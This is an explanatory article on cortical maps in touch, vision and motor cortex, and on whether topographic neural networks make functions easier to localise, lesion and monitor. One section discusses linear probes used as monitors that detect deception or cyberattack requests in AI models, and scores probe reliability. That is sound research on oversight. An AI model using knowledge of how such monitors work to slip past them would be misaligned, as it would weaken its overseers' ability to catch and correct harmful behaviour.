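# Topographic Neural Networks and Cortical Maps: Whether Spatially Arranged Units Make AI Models Easier to Localise, Lesion and Monitor

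## Cortical maps, network units and the three claims to be tested

In neuroscience, a topographic map is an arrangement in which neighbouring positions in the brain respond to similar things. Much of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has such maps. A topographic neural network imitates them. Its designers give each unit a position on a two-dimensional grid (the sheet) and train the network so that neighbouring units respond alike. Much of this work aims at better models of the brain. Some of it also suggests a possible practical benefit, since a function located in one place should be easier to find, remove and monitor than one spread through the whole network.

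Signals from the skin travel through the spinal cord and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to a strip of cortex near the top of the head that contains a map of the body. Adjacent patches of skin send their signals to adjacent patches of the strip, an arrangement neuroscientists call somatotopy. The fingers take up far more of the strip than their size would suggest, and the trunk far less. The equivalent for vision is retinotopy, in which adjacent points on the retina project to adjacent points in the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head. Damage to a small area there leaves a blind spot in the matching part of the visual field, so a doctor can infer where the damage is from where the blind spot is.

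### Units, activations and features

An artificial network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, and each unit in the layer computes one new number from that list. In a common design, unit $i$ multiplies every incoming number $x_j$ by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds up the products and a constant $b_i$, and replaces a negative total with zero:

$$a_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j w_{ij}x_j + b_i\Big)$$

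The result, $a_i$, is the unit's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network's final output is good. Units correspond roughly to neurons, and many papers call them neurons. A layer with $d$ units turns each input into $d$ activations, which one can picture as a point in $d$-dimensional space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a face or the fact that a noun is plural. The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and tentatively favoured calling a feature any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a unit. Real networks are often too small to do this, and in large language models a single unit rarely seems to match one clean feature. A feature more often corresponds to a direction,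 which is a particular pattern of activation across many units, and it is strong when the activations lie far along that direction.

The leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with three colours and two units. The pair of activations is $(1, 0)$ for red, $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ for green and $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$ for blue, which are evenly spaced around a circle. Neither unit responds to only one colour. The first goes up for red and down for green and blue, while the second goes up for green and down for blue. With fewer units than colours, some mixtures become indistinguishable. For example, dark red (one-third red) and medium salmon pink (full red with two-thirds green and two-thirds blue) both produce $(1/3, 0)$. But if no more than two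 of the three colours ever occur together, salmon never arises and each pair of activations corresponds to only one mixture.

Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important. When they were absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition complicates mapping because each unit has only one position. A unit that helps represent both a face feature and a grammar feature can be placed among the face units or the grammar units, but hardly among both.

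### Tools for finding, removing and reading functions

A localiser is a contrast between two sets of stimuli. In people, researchers run it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The voxels that respond more to faces than to objects, for example, mark out the fusiform face area. In *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*, Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) explain that each participant needs a separate scan because such regions lie in roughly the same place in nearly everyone, but their exact location varies from brain to brain. The same method works on networks with little change. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares each unit's activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, ranks the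 units by a t-statistic (the difference in means relative to the noise) and keeps the top 1%. The selectivity of a unit or region is the margin by which it responds more to one category than to others.

A lesion in a brain is damage to tissue. To lesion a network, an experimenter sets chosen activations to zero or another uninformative value and measures which tasks the network then performs worse on. A related method, activation patching, copies activations from the run on one input into the run on another and measures how much the output changes.

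A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to detect a property of interest. The usual kind is linear: it gives each unit a weight $\theta_i$, computes the weighted sum of the activations, $\sum_i \theta_i a_i$, and reports the property when this score passes a threshold. One kind of monitor is a probe that runs alongside a working model to detect signs of, say, deception or a request for help with a cyberattack.

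A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one feature, which would undo the mixing that superposition causes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the method back to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. They also list as a problem that the features it finds can change with the random starting point of training. Like the first network's units, the dictionary's entries have no positions relative to one another.

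### A place in tissue and a number in a list

A cortical cell has a physical location. It shares a blood supply with the cells around it, and its connections take more material and energy to build and run the longer they are. Strokes, tumours, electrodes and scanners all affect or measure particular places, which is why a map of the cortex is useful to the people who deal with them.

A unit in an ordinary fully connected layer has an index but no position, so unit 12 is no closer to unit 13 than to unit 4,000. Shuffling the units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, would leave the network's outputs unchanged. *Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) takes the contrast between such networks and the brain as the starting point for its topographic language model. It describes the brain's spatial organisation as one way in which the brain is easier to interpret than a modern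 network, and describes ordinary networks as "disorganized vector spaces that are difficult to visualize and interpret".

Topographic training gives units the neighbours they otherwise lack, typically through a penalty that is low when neighbouring units are similar. The idea that people could then inspect and control the model as a neurologist examines a patient combines three separate claims.

1. **The location claim.** Units with similar responses sit together on the sheet.
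2. **The removal claim.** Removing a region of the sheet removes one function and spares the others.
3. **The monitoring claim.** A monitor works better, or costs less, because of the map.

An invented example shows how the three claims differ. A network has a layer of 100 units and classifies whether a photograph shows a face and whether it shows an indoor scene. Ten of the units rise by 1.0 for a face and by 0.4 for an indoor scene. The other 90 rise by only 0.1 for a face and do not respond to the setting. The network outputs "face" when the activations of all 100 units add up to more than 6. It outputs "indoor scene" when the total for the ten strong units is clearly higher than the face signal in the other 90 can explain.

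Suppose someone now arranges these units on a ten-by-ten sheet, after training, with the ten strong ones together in a corner. The location claim holds, because a face localiser picks out one compact patch. If the patch is silenced, the network still recognises faces, because the remaining 90 units still add up to 9 for every face, but it can no longer tell indoors from outdoors. The removal claim therefore fails about as badly as it could. For monitoring, a face probe gives every photograph the same score as before the units had positions, using the same 100 multiplications. A monitor could do less computation by reading only the ten units in the corner, but it could pick out those units just as well from a list of their index numbers.

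In this example the map was made after training, so it could not have changed what the units compute. In real topographic networks the penalty acts during training and can change it. The penalty might concentrate a function in its patch or only make the layout more orderly, and a picture of the sheet looks much the same in both cases.

### What evidence each claim needs

All three claims need a non-topographic control, meaning the same model trained on the same data without the topographic penalty. The control should also perform about as well at its task, which can be hard to arrange. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained image classifiers with and without such a penalty. At its strongest setting, the penalty lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 59.6%. The activations also became somewhat sparser,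 but differences in accuracy statistically accounted for 72% of the variation in the paper's sparsity measure across all the trained models. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from lower accuracy rather than from topography.

Researchers can test the location claim by measuring distances on the sheet. They can check whether two units' responses become less similar as the distance between the units grows, or whether the units that a localiser selects lie closer together than expected by chance. The comparison with the control is meaningful only if the control's units have positions on an identical sheet. Selectivity must also be measured on fresh stimuli, because the top 1% of units in any noisy measurement will look selective on the data used to select them. In people, Marvi and colleagues address this by selecting voxels on the odd-numbered scanning runs, measuring them on the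 even-numbered runs, and then swapping the two.

Testing the removal claim requires lesions, because units that respond strongly to a task may not be needed for it. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, ran localisers for mathematics and for reasoning about other people's beliefs on 16 ordinary models, then zeroed the top 1% of units. This did not reduce performance significantly more than zeroing random units or the least active ones. On one mathematics benchmark, zeroing the least active units did the most damage. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that zeroing can also harm a model for reasons unrelated to the units' function. A convincing experiment therefore compares lesions to the region with lesions to other regions of equal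 size, and measures their effects on several tasks. The strongest evidence is a double dissociation, in which lesion A harms task 1 and spares task 2 while lesion B does the reverse.

A clean dissociation would not by itself show that the map was responsible. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six language models that have no map. For each of 46 tasks, they found the 0.1% of units that mattered most and replaced those units' activations with values from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average on other tasks in the same domain, such as language or physical reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks in different domains. Functions can therefore be separable in a network whose units have no positions. Discussing their own topographic model in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with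 a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that localisers allow similar lesions in models without a map. Supporting the removal claim therefore requires evidence that removing a compact region of the sheet produces a cleaner dissociation than removing an equally large set of units chosen from the control.

Ranka and colleagues come close to that test. They patched the 16 units most active for a given class of image and compared the change in output with the change from patching 16 random units. The ratio was 2.79 in the strongly topographic model and 1.68 in the control. The difference is real, but the experimenters picked the units by activation, not position, and those units lay only 6.1% closer together on the sheet than their counterparts in the control. The result supports a claim about sets of units more than one about regions, and single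 units were no more selective than before.

Testing the monitoring claim requires running a monitor on both models and scoring it. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) uses a suitable score, the share of bad cases a probe catches when it raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. The paper also varies how many examples of the bad behaviour the probe is trained on, since a developer may have only a handful. If a map let a probe reach the same score with three examples where the control's probe needed ten, that would be a worthwhile benefit.

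Topographic maps look less promising as a way to save computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their probes for cyberattack requests rival or beat a separate language model used as the monitor. The probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations, so a map could save very little more. However, probes trained on short prompts do badly on long ones, and a map might conceivably help with that. Showing that it helps would require training the same probe on short prompts in a topographic model and in its control, then finding that the topographic model's probe loses less performance on long prompts.

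## How the body and the visual field are mapped onto cortex

The best-known map of the human body in the cortex comes from Wilder Penfield and Edwin Boldrey's *Somatic motor and sensory representation in the cerebral cortex of man* (1937). The two Montreal neurosurgeons operated on patients under local anaesthetic, touched the exposed brain with an electrode and asked what the patients felt. A small current at one point might cause tingling in the thumb, and at a nearby point in the index finger. According to *Somatotopic Mapping of the Fingers in the Somatosensory Cortex* (Janko, Thoenes and colleagues, 2022), the fingers took up more than a sixth of the sensory area, and the hands, lips and tongue had the most stimulation points. More sensitive skin takes up more cortex, which is called cortical magnification. The homunculus, a drawing of a distorted body stretched along the cortex, became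 a textbook standard.

According to *Somatotopic Arrangement of the Human Primary Somatosensory Cortex* (Willoughby, Thoenes and Bolding, 2021), the main worry about electrical stimulation is that the current bypasses the skin, nerves and spinal cord, so it may not activate the cortex as a real touch does. Electrodes also reach only the outer surface of the brain, and much of the body map lies inside a fold. The sensory strip has four parallel parts, numbered 3a, 3b, 1 and 2. Area 3a lies at the bottom of a deep groove called the central sulcus, area 3b on the groove's rear wall, area 1 on top of the ridge behind it, and area 2 on the far side of that ridge. The clearest map of the fingers is in area 3b, mostly out of the electrode's reach.

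### The order and spacing of the fingers

With fMRI, researchers can instead stimulate the skin and look for voxels that respond. A device brushes, vibrates or blows air on one finger at a time. Janko and colleagues reviewed 21 such studies. All but one found the same order, with the thumb lowest and furthest to the side, and the little finger highest and nearest the midline. They concluded that fMRI maps the fingers reliably across groups of people. They had less evidence for individuals, because they knew of only one study that had fully measured how well a person's map repeats over a long period.

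The whole hand fits into a short stretch of cortex. van Westen, Fransson and colleagues (2004), in *Fingersomatotopy in area 3b*, brushed people's fingers with a toothbrush and located the strongest cortical response to each. In the 17 people they analysed, the peaks for the thumb and little finger were 17.2 mm apart on average. The peaks for the thumb and index finger averaged 10.6 mm apart, and those for the other neighbouring pairs averaged 6.6 mm. These gaps add up to about 30 mm, nearly twice the direct distance, so the peaks in each person must zigzag or follow a curve. The group's average peaks were perfectly ordered, but van Westen and colleagues warn that these averages cannot predict where a finger's peak will be in a particular person.

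Schweisfurth, Frahm and Schweizer (2014), in *Individual fMRI maps of all phalanges and digit bases of all fingers*, mapped individuals in more detail by stimulating 19 sites on the right hand, covering every segment of every finger and the pads at the base. The tips of the thumb and little finger were mapped 16.7 mm apart in cortex. For each person, they checked the order of the five fingers separately for the fingertips and the two lower segments. The order was correct in 19 of 25 cases, and each of the six errors was a swap between neighbouring fingers. The order of segments within a finger was consistent across people only for the little finger.

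Three people came back for a second session, and their peaks moved by 2.9 mm on average. With an error of that size, researchers can tell most fingers apart but can't learn much about the segments of one finger, whose peaks were typically only 2 to 7 mm apart.

A map of peak responses also doesn't show how far the responses spread. Sanchez Panchuelo, Besle and colleagues (2018), in *Somatotopy in the Human Somatosensory System*, used a 7-tesla scanner, whose strong magnet allows smaller voxels, here 1.5 mm across. In all six people in the finger-mapping experiment, the fingers were mapped in order in the primary sensory strip. The researchers stimulated the fingers of four other people on independent schedules to measure overlap. Each finger's zone responded most to its own finger but also to the neighbouring ones. In the secondary somatosensory cortex, a region lower on the side of the brain,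 the fingers largely overlapped, and only one of the six people showed any finger order. The coarser divisions between face, hand and foot were still present there.

Overlap increases within the primary strip too, from area 3b back to areas 1 and 2. Janko and colleagues attribute this to larger receptive fields. A neuron's receptive field is the patch of skin, or the part of the visual field, where a stimulus changes its activity. In monkeys, receptive fields in areas 1 and 2 can cover several fingers. One human study in the review found that the blood response came half a second earlier in area 3b than in the other areas. Touch signals therefore probably arrive first in area 3b, which has the sharpest map, and later areas combine information from several fingers.

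The analysis also affects how sharp a map looks. Overduin and Servos (2008), in *Symmetric Sensorimotor Somatotopy*, blew air on the thumb, index and ring fingers and found widespread responses in both sensory and motor cortex, often roughly mirrored across the central sulcus. They had previously found compact finger maps with the same technique, but that analysis kept only connected groups of voxels whose response order reversed when the air moved along the finger in the opposite direction. Both descriptions can be right, since a compact zone of strong, orderly responses can sit inside a much larger area that also reacts to the finger.

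### The whole body against the homunculus

Few researchers have mapped the whole body with fMRI, partly because it is hard to touch many places on someone lying in a scanner. Willoughby and colleagues built eight small stimulators from LEGO cylinders and placed them on the foot, shin, thigh, trunk, forearm, middle fingertip, neck and forehead. The stimulators rolled toothed wheels back and forth over the skin.

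The results from six people partly matched Penfield's. The foot and leg were mapped to the top of the brain and the inner surface between the hemispheres, and the arm and finger were further down. One fingertip accounted for more than a third of the responding cortex in every person. Penfield's homunculus has the face and neck below the hand, but their strongest responses were mostly above it, in the upper third of the strip. Four people also had the expected zone below the hand, usually with weaker responses. Willoughby and colleagues describe this as the first fMRI evidence of more than one head and neck area in the human primary sensory strip.

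That finding comes from six people, so it needs replication. The stimulators ran in a fixed order, so participants could anticipate each touch, which may have altered their responses. The maps also varied a lot. The main fingertip area ranged from 335 to 1,340 square millimetres, and in some people stimulating the thigh or trunk produced no detectable zone at all. Some of the variation may come from how firmly the straps held each stimulator.

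### Mapping the visual field with rings and wedges

The visual field is easier to map than the body, because a screen can stimulate any point in it. In *Visual Field Maps in Human Cortex*, Wandell, Dumoulin and Brewer (2007) explain the standard method, which moves a stimulus across the visual field and uses the timing of each cortical location's response to work out which part of the field it represents.

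1. The person stares at a dot in the middle of the screen, which keeps the image steady on the retina.
2. A patterned ring expands from the dot to the edge of the screen, then starts again. A voxel that prefers positions 5 degrees from the dot responds each time the ring passes 5 degrees. The timing of its peak therefore gives its preferred distance from the centre of gaze, or eccentricity.
3. A patterned wedge rotates around the dot like the hand of a clock. The timing of the peak now gives the preferred angle.
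4. The two measurements together give each voxel a preferred position in the visual field. Researchers colour the voxels by position on a flattened or inflated picture of the cortex.

The blood response lags several seconds behind the neurons, which would shift every estimated position. Experimenters can correct for this by running the stimulus in both directions. Suppose a wedge takes 36 seconds to go round, and a voxel responds most to a position a quarter of the way round clockwise. The wedge reaches this position after 9 seconds going clockwise and 27 seconds going anticlockwise. With a lag of 5 seconds, the peaks come at 14 and 32 seconds. They still differ by 18 seconds, so the experimenter can recover the position without knowing the lag. Sanchez Panchuelo and colleagues used the same technique for touch, stimulating the fingers from thumb to little finger and then in reverse.

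In the primary visual cortex (V1), the signal changes by only 1% to 3%, but this is typically 15 to 20 standard deviations above the noise. Preferred position changes smoothly along the cortex. The method works less well where receptive fields are large or include the centre of gaze. A rotating wedge always touches the central dot, so a neuron centred there responds about equally at every moment, and its voxel shows no peak. A voxel that responds to the whole screen also shows no peak and can look unresponsive.

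### Fitting a population receptive field

Serge Dumoulin and Brian Wandell addressed these problems in *Population receptive field estimates in human visual cortex* (2008). Their method estimates both the position and the size of the region to which a voxel responds. This region is the voxel's population receptive field, because it pools the fields of all the neurons inside. The model treats it as a round patch that is most sensitive at its centre $(x_0, y_0)$ and fades outwards at a rate set by its size $\sigma$. The predicted signal at time $t$ is

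$$\hat r(t) = \beta\left[\sum_{x,y} s(x,y,t)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x_0)^2+(y-y_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right] * h(t)$$

Here $s(x,y,t)$ is 1 where the pattern covers the screen at time $t$ and 0 elsewhere, so the sum measures how much of the stimulus falls on the patch. The asterisk stands for convolution with $h(t)$, which delays and smears the result as the blood response does. The factor $\beta$ sets the signal's strength.

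The computer starts with a guess for the centre, size and strength, predicts the voxel's signal for the whole scan, and adjusts the guess to reduce the squared error between the predicted and measured signals. *Identification of the ventral occipital visual field maps in the human brain* uses a coarse search followed by a finer one. The voxel's eccentricity is the distance of the fitted centre from the dot, $\sqrt{x_0^2+y_0^2}$. Periods with a blank screen help in fitting large receptive fields, because even a voxel that responds to every position should stop responding when the screen is blank.

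Dumoulin and Wandell found that the fields get larger with distance from the centre of gaze, and are larger in visual areas beyond V1 than in V1 itself. Other researchers have since fitted similar models to touch, and several of the studies that Janko and colleagues reviewed found larger fields in areas 1 and 2 than in 3b. A large $\sigma$ can mean that each neuron in the voxel has a large field, or that the neurons have small fields scattered over a wide area.

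The method works in large samples. *The Human Connectome Project 7 Tesla retinotopy dataset*, by Van Essen, Yacoub and colleagues, reports results for 181 healthy young adults, scanned with 1.6 mm voxels.

### How much cortex each degree of vision gets

V1 devotes far more space to the centre of gaze than to the edges of the visual field. Horton and Hoyt (1991), in *The representation of the visual field in human striate cortex*, compared brain scans of patients who had damage to the visual cortex with the blind areas in their vision. They concluded that the standard map, by the neurologist Gordon Holmes, gave central vision too little cortex. Their revised rule for the magnification $M$, in millimetres of cortex per degree of vision, at an eccentricity of $E$ degrees is

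$$M = \frac{17.3}{E + 0.75}$$

Adding up the millimetres from the centre outwards gives the distance $D$ along the cortex from the point that represents the centre of gaze:

$$D = \int_0^E \frac{17.3}{e + 0.75}\,de = 17.3\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{E}{0.75}\right)$$

| Eccentricity (degrees) | Cortex per degree (mm) | Distance from the centre's representation (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
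| 5 | 3.0 | 35.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 46.1 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 57.4 |
| 40 | 0.42 | 69.1 |

The first degree of eccentricity takes up nearly 15 mm of cortex, more than the whole span from 20 to 40 degrees. A 2 mm voxel therefore covers less than a tenth of a degree at the centre of gaze but more than a degree at 10 degrees from the centre. Squaring $M$ gives the area of cortex per square degree. Using this measure, *Unpacking the V1 map* puts half of V1's area within 12 degrees of the centre, a region that makes up about 2% of the visual field.

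The rule is an average, and it treats all directions from the centre alike. Wandell and colleagues report that the area of V1 varies by up to a factor of 2.5 among people with normal vision. Benson, Kupers and colleagues (2021) found that magnification also differed substantially around the visual field in 163 people (*Cortical magnification in human visual cortex parallels task performance*). *Unpacking the V1 map* reports about twice as much magnification along the horizontal axis as along the vertical.

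The rule is still useful where direct measurement is impractical. *Mapping human visual contrast sensitivity and vision loss across the visual field* used the shape of each person's brain to predict maps for people who might be unable to keep their eyes still. The predicted eccentricities were inaccurate, so the study corrected them with Horton and Hoyt's model.

### Why fMRI needs neighbouring neurons to agree

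fMRI can find these maps only because neighbouring neurons have similar preferences. Wandell and colleagues give a figure of about 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of cortex. A voxel 1.5 mm across therefore contains roughly 170,000 neurons, and the scanner records one number for all of them.

In a simple example, every neuron in such a voxel prefers either the thumb or the little finger, and responds one unit more strongly to the finger it prefers. If 90% prefer the thumb, the average response to the thumb is 0.8 units higher than to the little finger. If each neuron's preference is random, the two groups almost cancel, leaving a difference of typically about $1/\sqrt{170{,}000}$, or 0.0024 units, over 300 times smaller. A signal 15 to 20 standard deviations above the noise would shrink to about a twentieth of one standard deviation, so the scan would show almost nothing even though every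 neuron was as selective as before.

The lack of a map in a scan is therefore weak evidence that a region does not distinguish two things. The overlapping finger responses in secondary somatosensory cortex could come from neurons that each respond to several fingers, which the monkey research supports, or from finely mixed neurons that each respond to one finger.

Blood vessels can cause the opposite error. A large vein collects blood from a wide area, so several fingers can appear to activate the same spot. Schweisfurth and colleagues looked for places where the activation peaks for three or more fingers lay within 3 mm of each other, and excluded the affected area if a scan showed a blood vessel there.

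In an artificial network, a researcher can read every unit's activation separately, so a localiser works just as well if the selected units are scattered. One of the main reasons neuroscientists value maps is that they make functions visible to a scanner, and this reason does not apply to artificial networks.

### Where one point on the body is not one point in the brain

Each point in the visual field has many counterparts in cortex, although people often describe these maps as point-to-point. Wandell and colleagues show 16 visual field maps in a single hemisphere, so a spot of light in one place can activate several separate patches of cortex. V1, V2 and V3 lie side by side, and eccentricity runs in parallel across them. Polar angle runs one way across V1 and reverses at the border with V2, and researchers find the borders by looking for these reversals. Wandell and colleagues think it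 likely that most visual functions involve more than one map and that each map takes part in more than one function.

The body map repeats in a similar way. One study in Janko and colleagues' review mapped three fingers in each of the four parts of the sensory strip. The map ran from base to tip in area 3a, tip to base in area 3b, base to tip in area 1, and tip to base in area 2.

The motor map, just in front of the central sulcus, also has gaps. In *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex* (2023), Evan Gordon and colleagues scanned a few people for many hours each and found the same pattern in averages from much larger groups. The foot, hand and mouth have separate zones, but three other regions, which they call inter-effector regions, interrupt the sequence. These regions are active during many kinds of movement, rather than those of one body part,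 and when people plan coordinated actions. They have strong functional connections to one another and to a network that helps control goal-directed behaviour. The order within the zones also differs from Penfield's. In the hand zone, for instance, the fingers are in the middle, with parts of the arm closer to the shoulder represented around them.

Even a zone that clearly belongs to one body part carries information about others. In *Beyond body maps* (2022), Dollyane Muret and colleagues compared patterns of activity across many voxels instead of identifying which body part each voxel responds to most strongly. In the foot zone, for example, the patterns for the hand and the lips differed, although neither activates that zone strongly. Activity in the foot and face zones also distinguished two movements of the same hand. Small differences across many voxels can form a distinguishable pattern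 even when no single voxel shows a clear difference.

Such a pattern shows that the information is present but doesn't establish that the brain uses it there, since the pattern could be a side effect of signals that matter elsewhere. A probe on a network's activations has the same limitation. Still, a map of preferences shows only where each body part has its strongest response, and the rest of the map can still carry information about that part.

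### Does the map change when a limb is gone?

For decades, amputation was the standard example of a cortical map reorganising. Tim Pons and colleagues studied monkeys about twelve years after surgeons had cut the sensory nerves from one arm. In *Massive cortical reorganization after sensory deafferentation in adult macaques* (1991), they reported that cortex that normally responds to the arm responded to the face instead. Herta Flor and colleagues (1995) then found that people with more phantom-limb pain had a larger apparent shift of the face map towards the missing hand's area. Reversing the shift was one possible treatment. More recently, *Cortical field maps across human sensory cortex* (Brewer and Barton, 2023) described body maps as able to change significantly through much of life, unlike visual maps.

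Tamar Makin and John Krakauer disputed much of this in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023). Many human studies had compared amputees with other people, without scans from before the amputation. Maps that assign each voxel to its strongest stimulus can also mislead. If the hand is left out of the comparison, these maps can assign the hand area to the lips even when its response to them is weak and has not grown.

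Hunter Schone and colleagues avoided both problems in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025). They scanned three adults before a planned arm amputation, while the participants moved their fingers and lips. In scans up to five years after the operation, the participants attempted the same finger movements with the phantom hand. The activity patterns for individual fingers had changed little, and the lip area had not spread into the hand area.

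This is strong evidence against a large takeover in these three people, because each served as their own comparison. It does not rule out small changes, and the study tested movement rather than touch, because a missing hand cannot be touched. It also does not explain what Pons and colleagues recorded in monkeys, whose injury was different. But it suggests that an adult's hand map can survive for years without any input from a hand.

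### Shorter wires as a reason for maps

One explanation for why the cortex has maps at all is that they save wiring, since longer connections cost more. If neurons with similar preferences exchange the most signals, putting them close together keeps the total length down. Dmitri Chklovskii and Alexei Koulakov set out the case in *Maps in the brain* (2004). In a simple version, the total length is

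$$L = \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert$$

where $p_i$ is the position of neuron $i$ and $c_{ij}$ is the number of connections between neurons $i$ and $j$. The best layout is the one with the smallest $L$. Suppose four neurons stand in a row one unit apart, and A connects to B, B to C, and C to D. In the order A, B, C, D, the connections have a total length of 3. In the order A, C, B, D, the total is 5. The connections are the same in both rows, so apart from small differences in delay the neurons compute the same thing.

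The explanation fits several features of real maps. The brain often needs to compare touch on neighbouring fingers, or neighbouring parts of an image. Visual maps are also mirror-reversed at the borders between them, which puts matching positions side by side there and should shorten some connections between maps. Brewer and Barton list efficient wiring as one likely benefit of grouping similar neurons, along with others such as effects on how neurons combine their inputs. Maps may also arise partly because of how brains develop. Growing nerve fibres follow chemical gradients that keep them roughly in order, and neurons that are often active together strengthen their connections. These accounts are compatible, since evolution could have favoured such developmental rules because they save wiring.

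However, neurons can prefer a feature without being arranged in a map of it. Neurons in V1 respond to edges at particular angles, and in cats neighbouring neurons prefer similar angles. Kenichi Ohki and colleagues (2005) recorded individual neurons in rats and found the preferred angles mixed together, although rat V1 does have a map of the visual field. The wiring explanation can account for this if rat neurons connect with little regard to preferred angle, because sorting them by angle would then not shorten their connections. There is even less reason for the units of an ordinary artificial network to be sorted, since its training does not penalise long connections.

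## What lesions reveal about cortical maps, and where they mislead

A scan shows which part of the cortex responds to a sight or a touch. To learn whether a person needs that part, researchers have to study damage to it or silence it with a drug. In the primary visual cortex (V1), the two kinds of evidence agree well, and doctors worked out the main features of its map from wounds long before brain scans existed.

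### Bullet wounds and blind patches

In the 1870s and 1880s, experimenters blinded dogs and monkeys by making large lesions at the back of the brain. This linked the area to sight but revealed little about any map. According to *Paton Prize Lecture Winner 2024*, a lecture on the neurologist Gordon Holmes, better evidence came with new rifles, whose bullets could destroy a small patch of cortex without killing the soldier. Japan's government assigned a young doctor, Tatsuji Inouye, to examine soldiers with brain injuries from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, because their pensions depended on how much sight they had lost. Inouye used landmarks on the skull to work out which part of the brain each bullet had crossed, then compared the damage with the soldier's scotoma, the blind patch in the visual field. He placed central vision at the occipital pole, the rearmost tip of the brain, and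 brain scans still show it there.

Few people noticed Inouye's 1909 monograph, but Holmes and the eye surgeon William Lister built on it during the First World War. They measured the visual fields of more than 400 wounded soldiers and traced the bullets' paths with X-rays and cross-sectional models of the head, according to the biography *Sir Gordon Morgan Holmes (1876–1965)*. Holmes's map later turned out to give central vision too little cortex, but its general layout was right.

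Bullets suited this work because their paths were unrelated to the brain's anatomy, so the damage differed from one soldier to the next. The test also worked well because it covered the whole visual field, so each soldier's remaining sight served as a comparison for the blind patch.

Magnification makes the size of a scotoma depend heavily on where the lesion is. Solving Horton and Hoyt's integrated rule for eccentricity gives the point in the visual field that corresponds to a distance $D$, in millimetres, from the representation of the centre of gaze:

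$$E = 0.75\left(e^{D/17.3} - 1\right)$$

Take two lesions that each destroy 10 mm of V1 along this direction.

| Position of the lesion (mm from the centre's representation) | Blind from (degrees) | Blind to (degrees) | Width of the blind patch (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 50 to 60 | 12.7 | 23.3 | 10.6 |

The second patch is more than five times as wide as the first, although the same amount of cortex is lost. The narrow one may be more disruptive, because it lies in the part of the visual field used for reading. Errors in locating a wound scale in the same way, so misplacing a bullet's path by 5 mm shifts the expected scotoma by about 1 degree in the first case and about 5 degrees in the second.

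In *Visually Driven Activation in Macaque Areas V2 and V3*, Schmid, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2009) deliberately made lesions of a similar size by removing V1 grey matter in two macaques. The lesions started 14 or 16 mm from the part of V1 that represents the centre of gaze and extended another 13 or 16 mm. The scotomas covered about 2 to 7 degrees from the centre of gaze. The human formula would predict roughly 1 to 4 degrees, but macaque V1 is smaller, so each millimetre covers more of the visual field.

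George Riddoch, who also examined soldiers with V1 wounds, noted that some could see movement in the blind part of the field. According to *Area V5*, a review of the brain's motion area, Holmes dismissed this. That was easy to do because Riddoch had assumed that the surviving motion sense lay within V1 itself, and a bullet was unlikely to destroy everything there except that. The experiment by Schmid and colleagues supports a different explanation. The parts of V2 and V3 that had lost their V1 input still responded to patterns, at about 20–30% of their earlier strength and in the usual map order, probably because signals reached them by routes that bypass V1. The monkeys were under anaesthetic, so the responses do not show that they saw anything, but such routes could explain how some patients detect things in a part of the field they call blind.

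### Silencing parts of the hand area

The motor cortex also has a map of the body, and the textbook homunculus shows the fingers in a row. If the row were real in the way V1's map is, a small lesion should weaken one finger or two neighbouring ones.

Strokes are a poor test of this because they are usually large, and patients recover over months as other parts of the nervous system take over some of the lost function. Experimenters can avoid both problems in monkeys by injecting muscimol, a drug that quickly and reversibly silences the neurons around the needle. Schieber and Poliakov (1998), in *Partial inactivation of the primary motor cortex hand area*, trained monkeys to bend or straighten one finger at a time, or the wrist, in response to a visual cue. They then made single injections at different points along the hand area and measured which movements were impaired.

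The injection site had little if any relation to which of a monkey's fingers were affected. An unimpaired finger could have impaired fingers on both sides. Sometimes a monkey could still bend a finger normally but not straighten it, or the reverse. Fingers could also become weak and slow without the monkey losing the ability to move one finger while keeping the others still.

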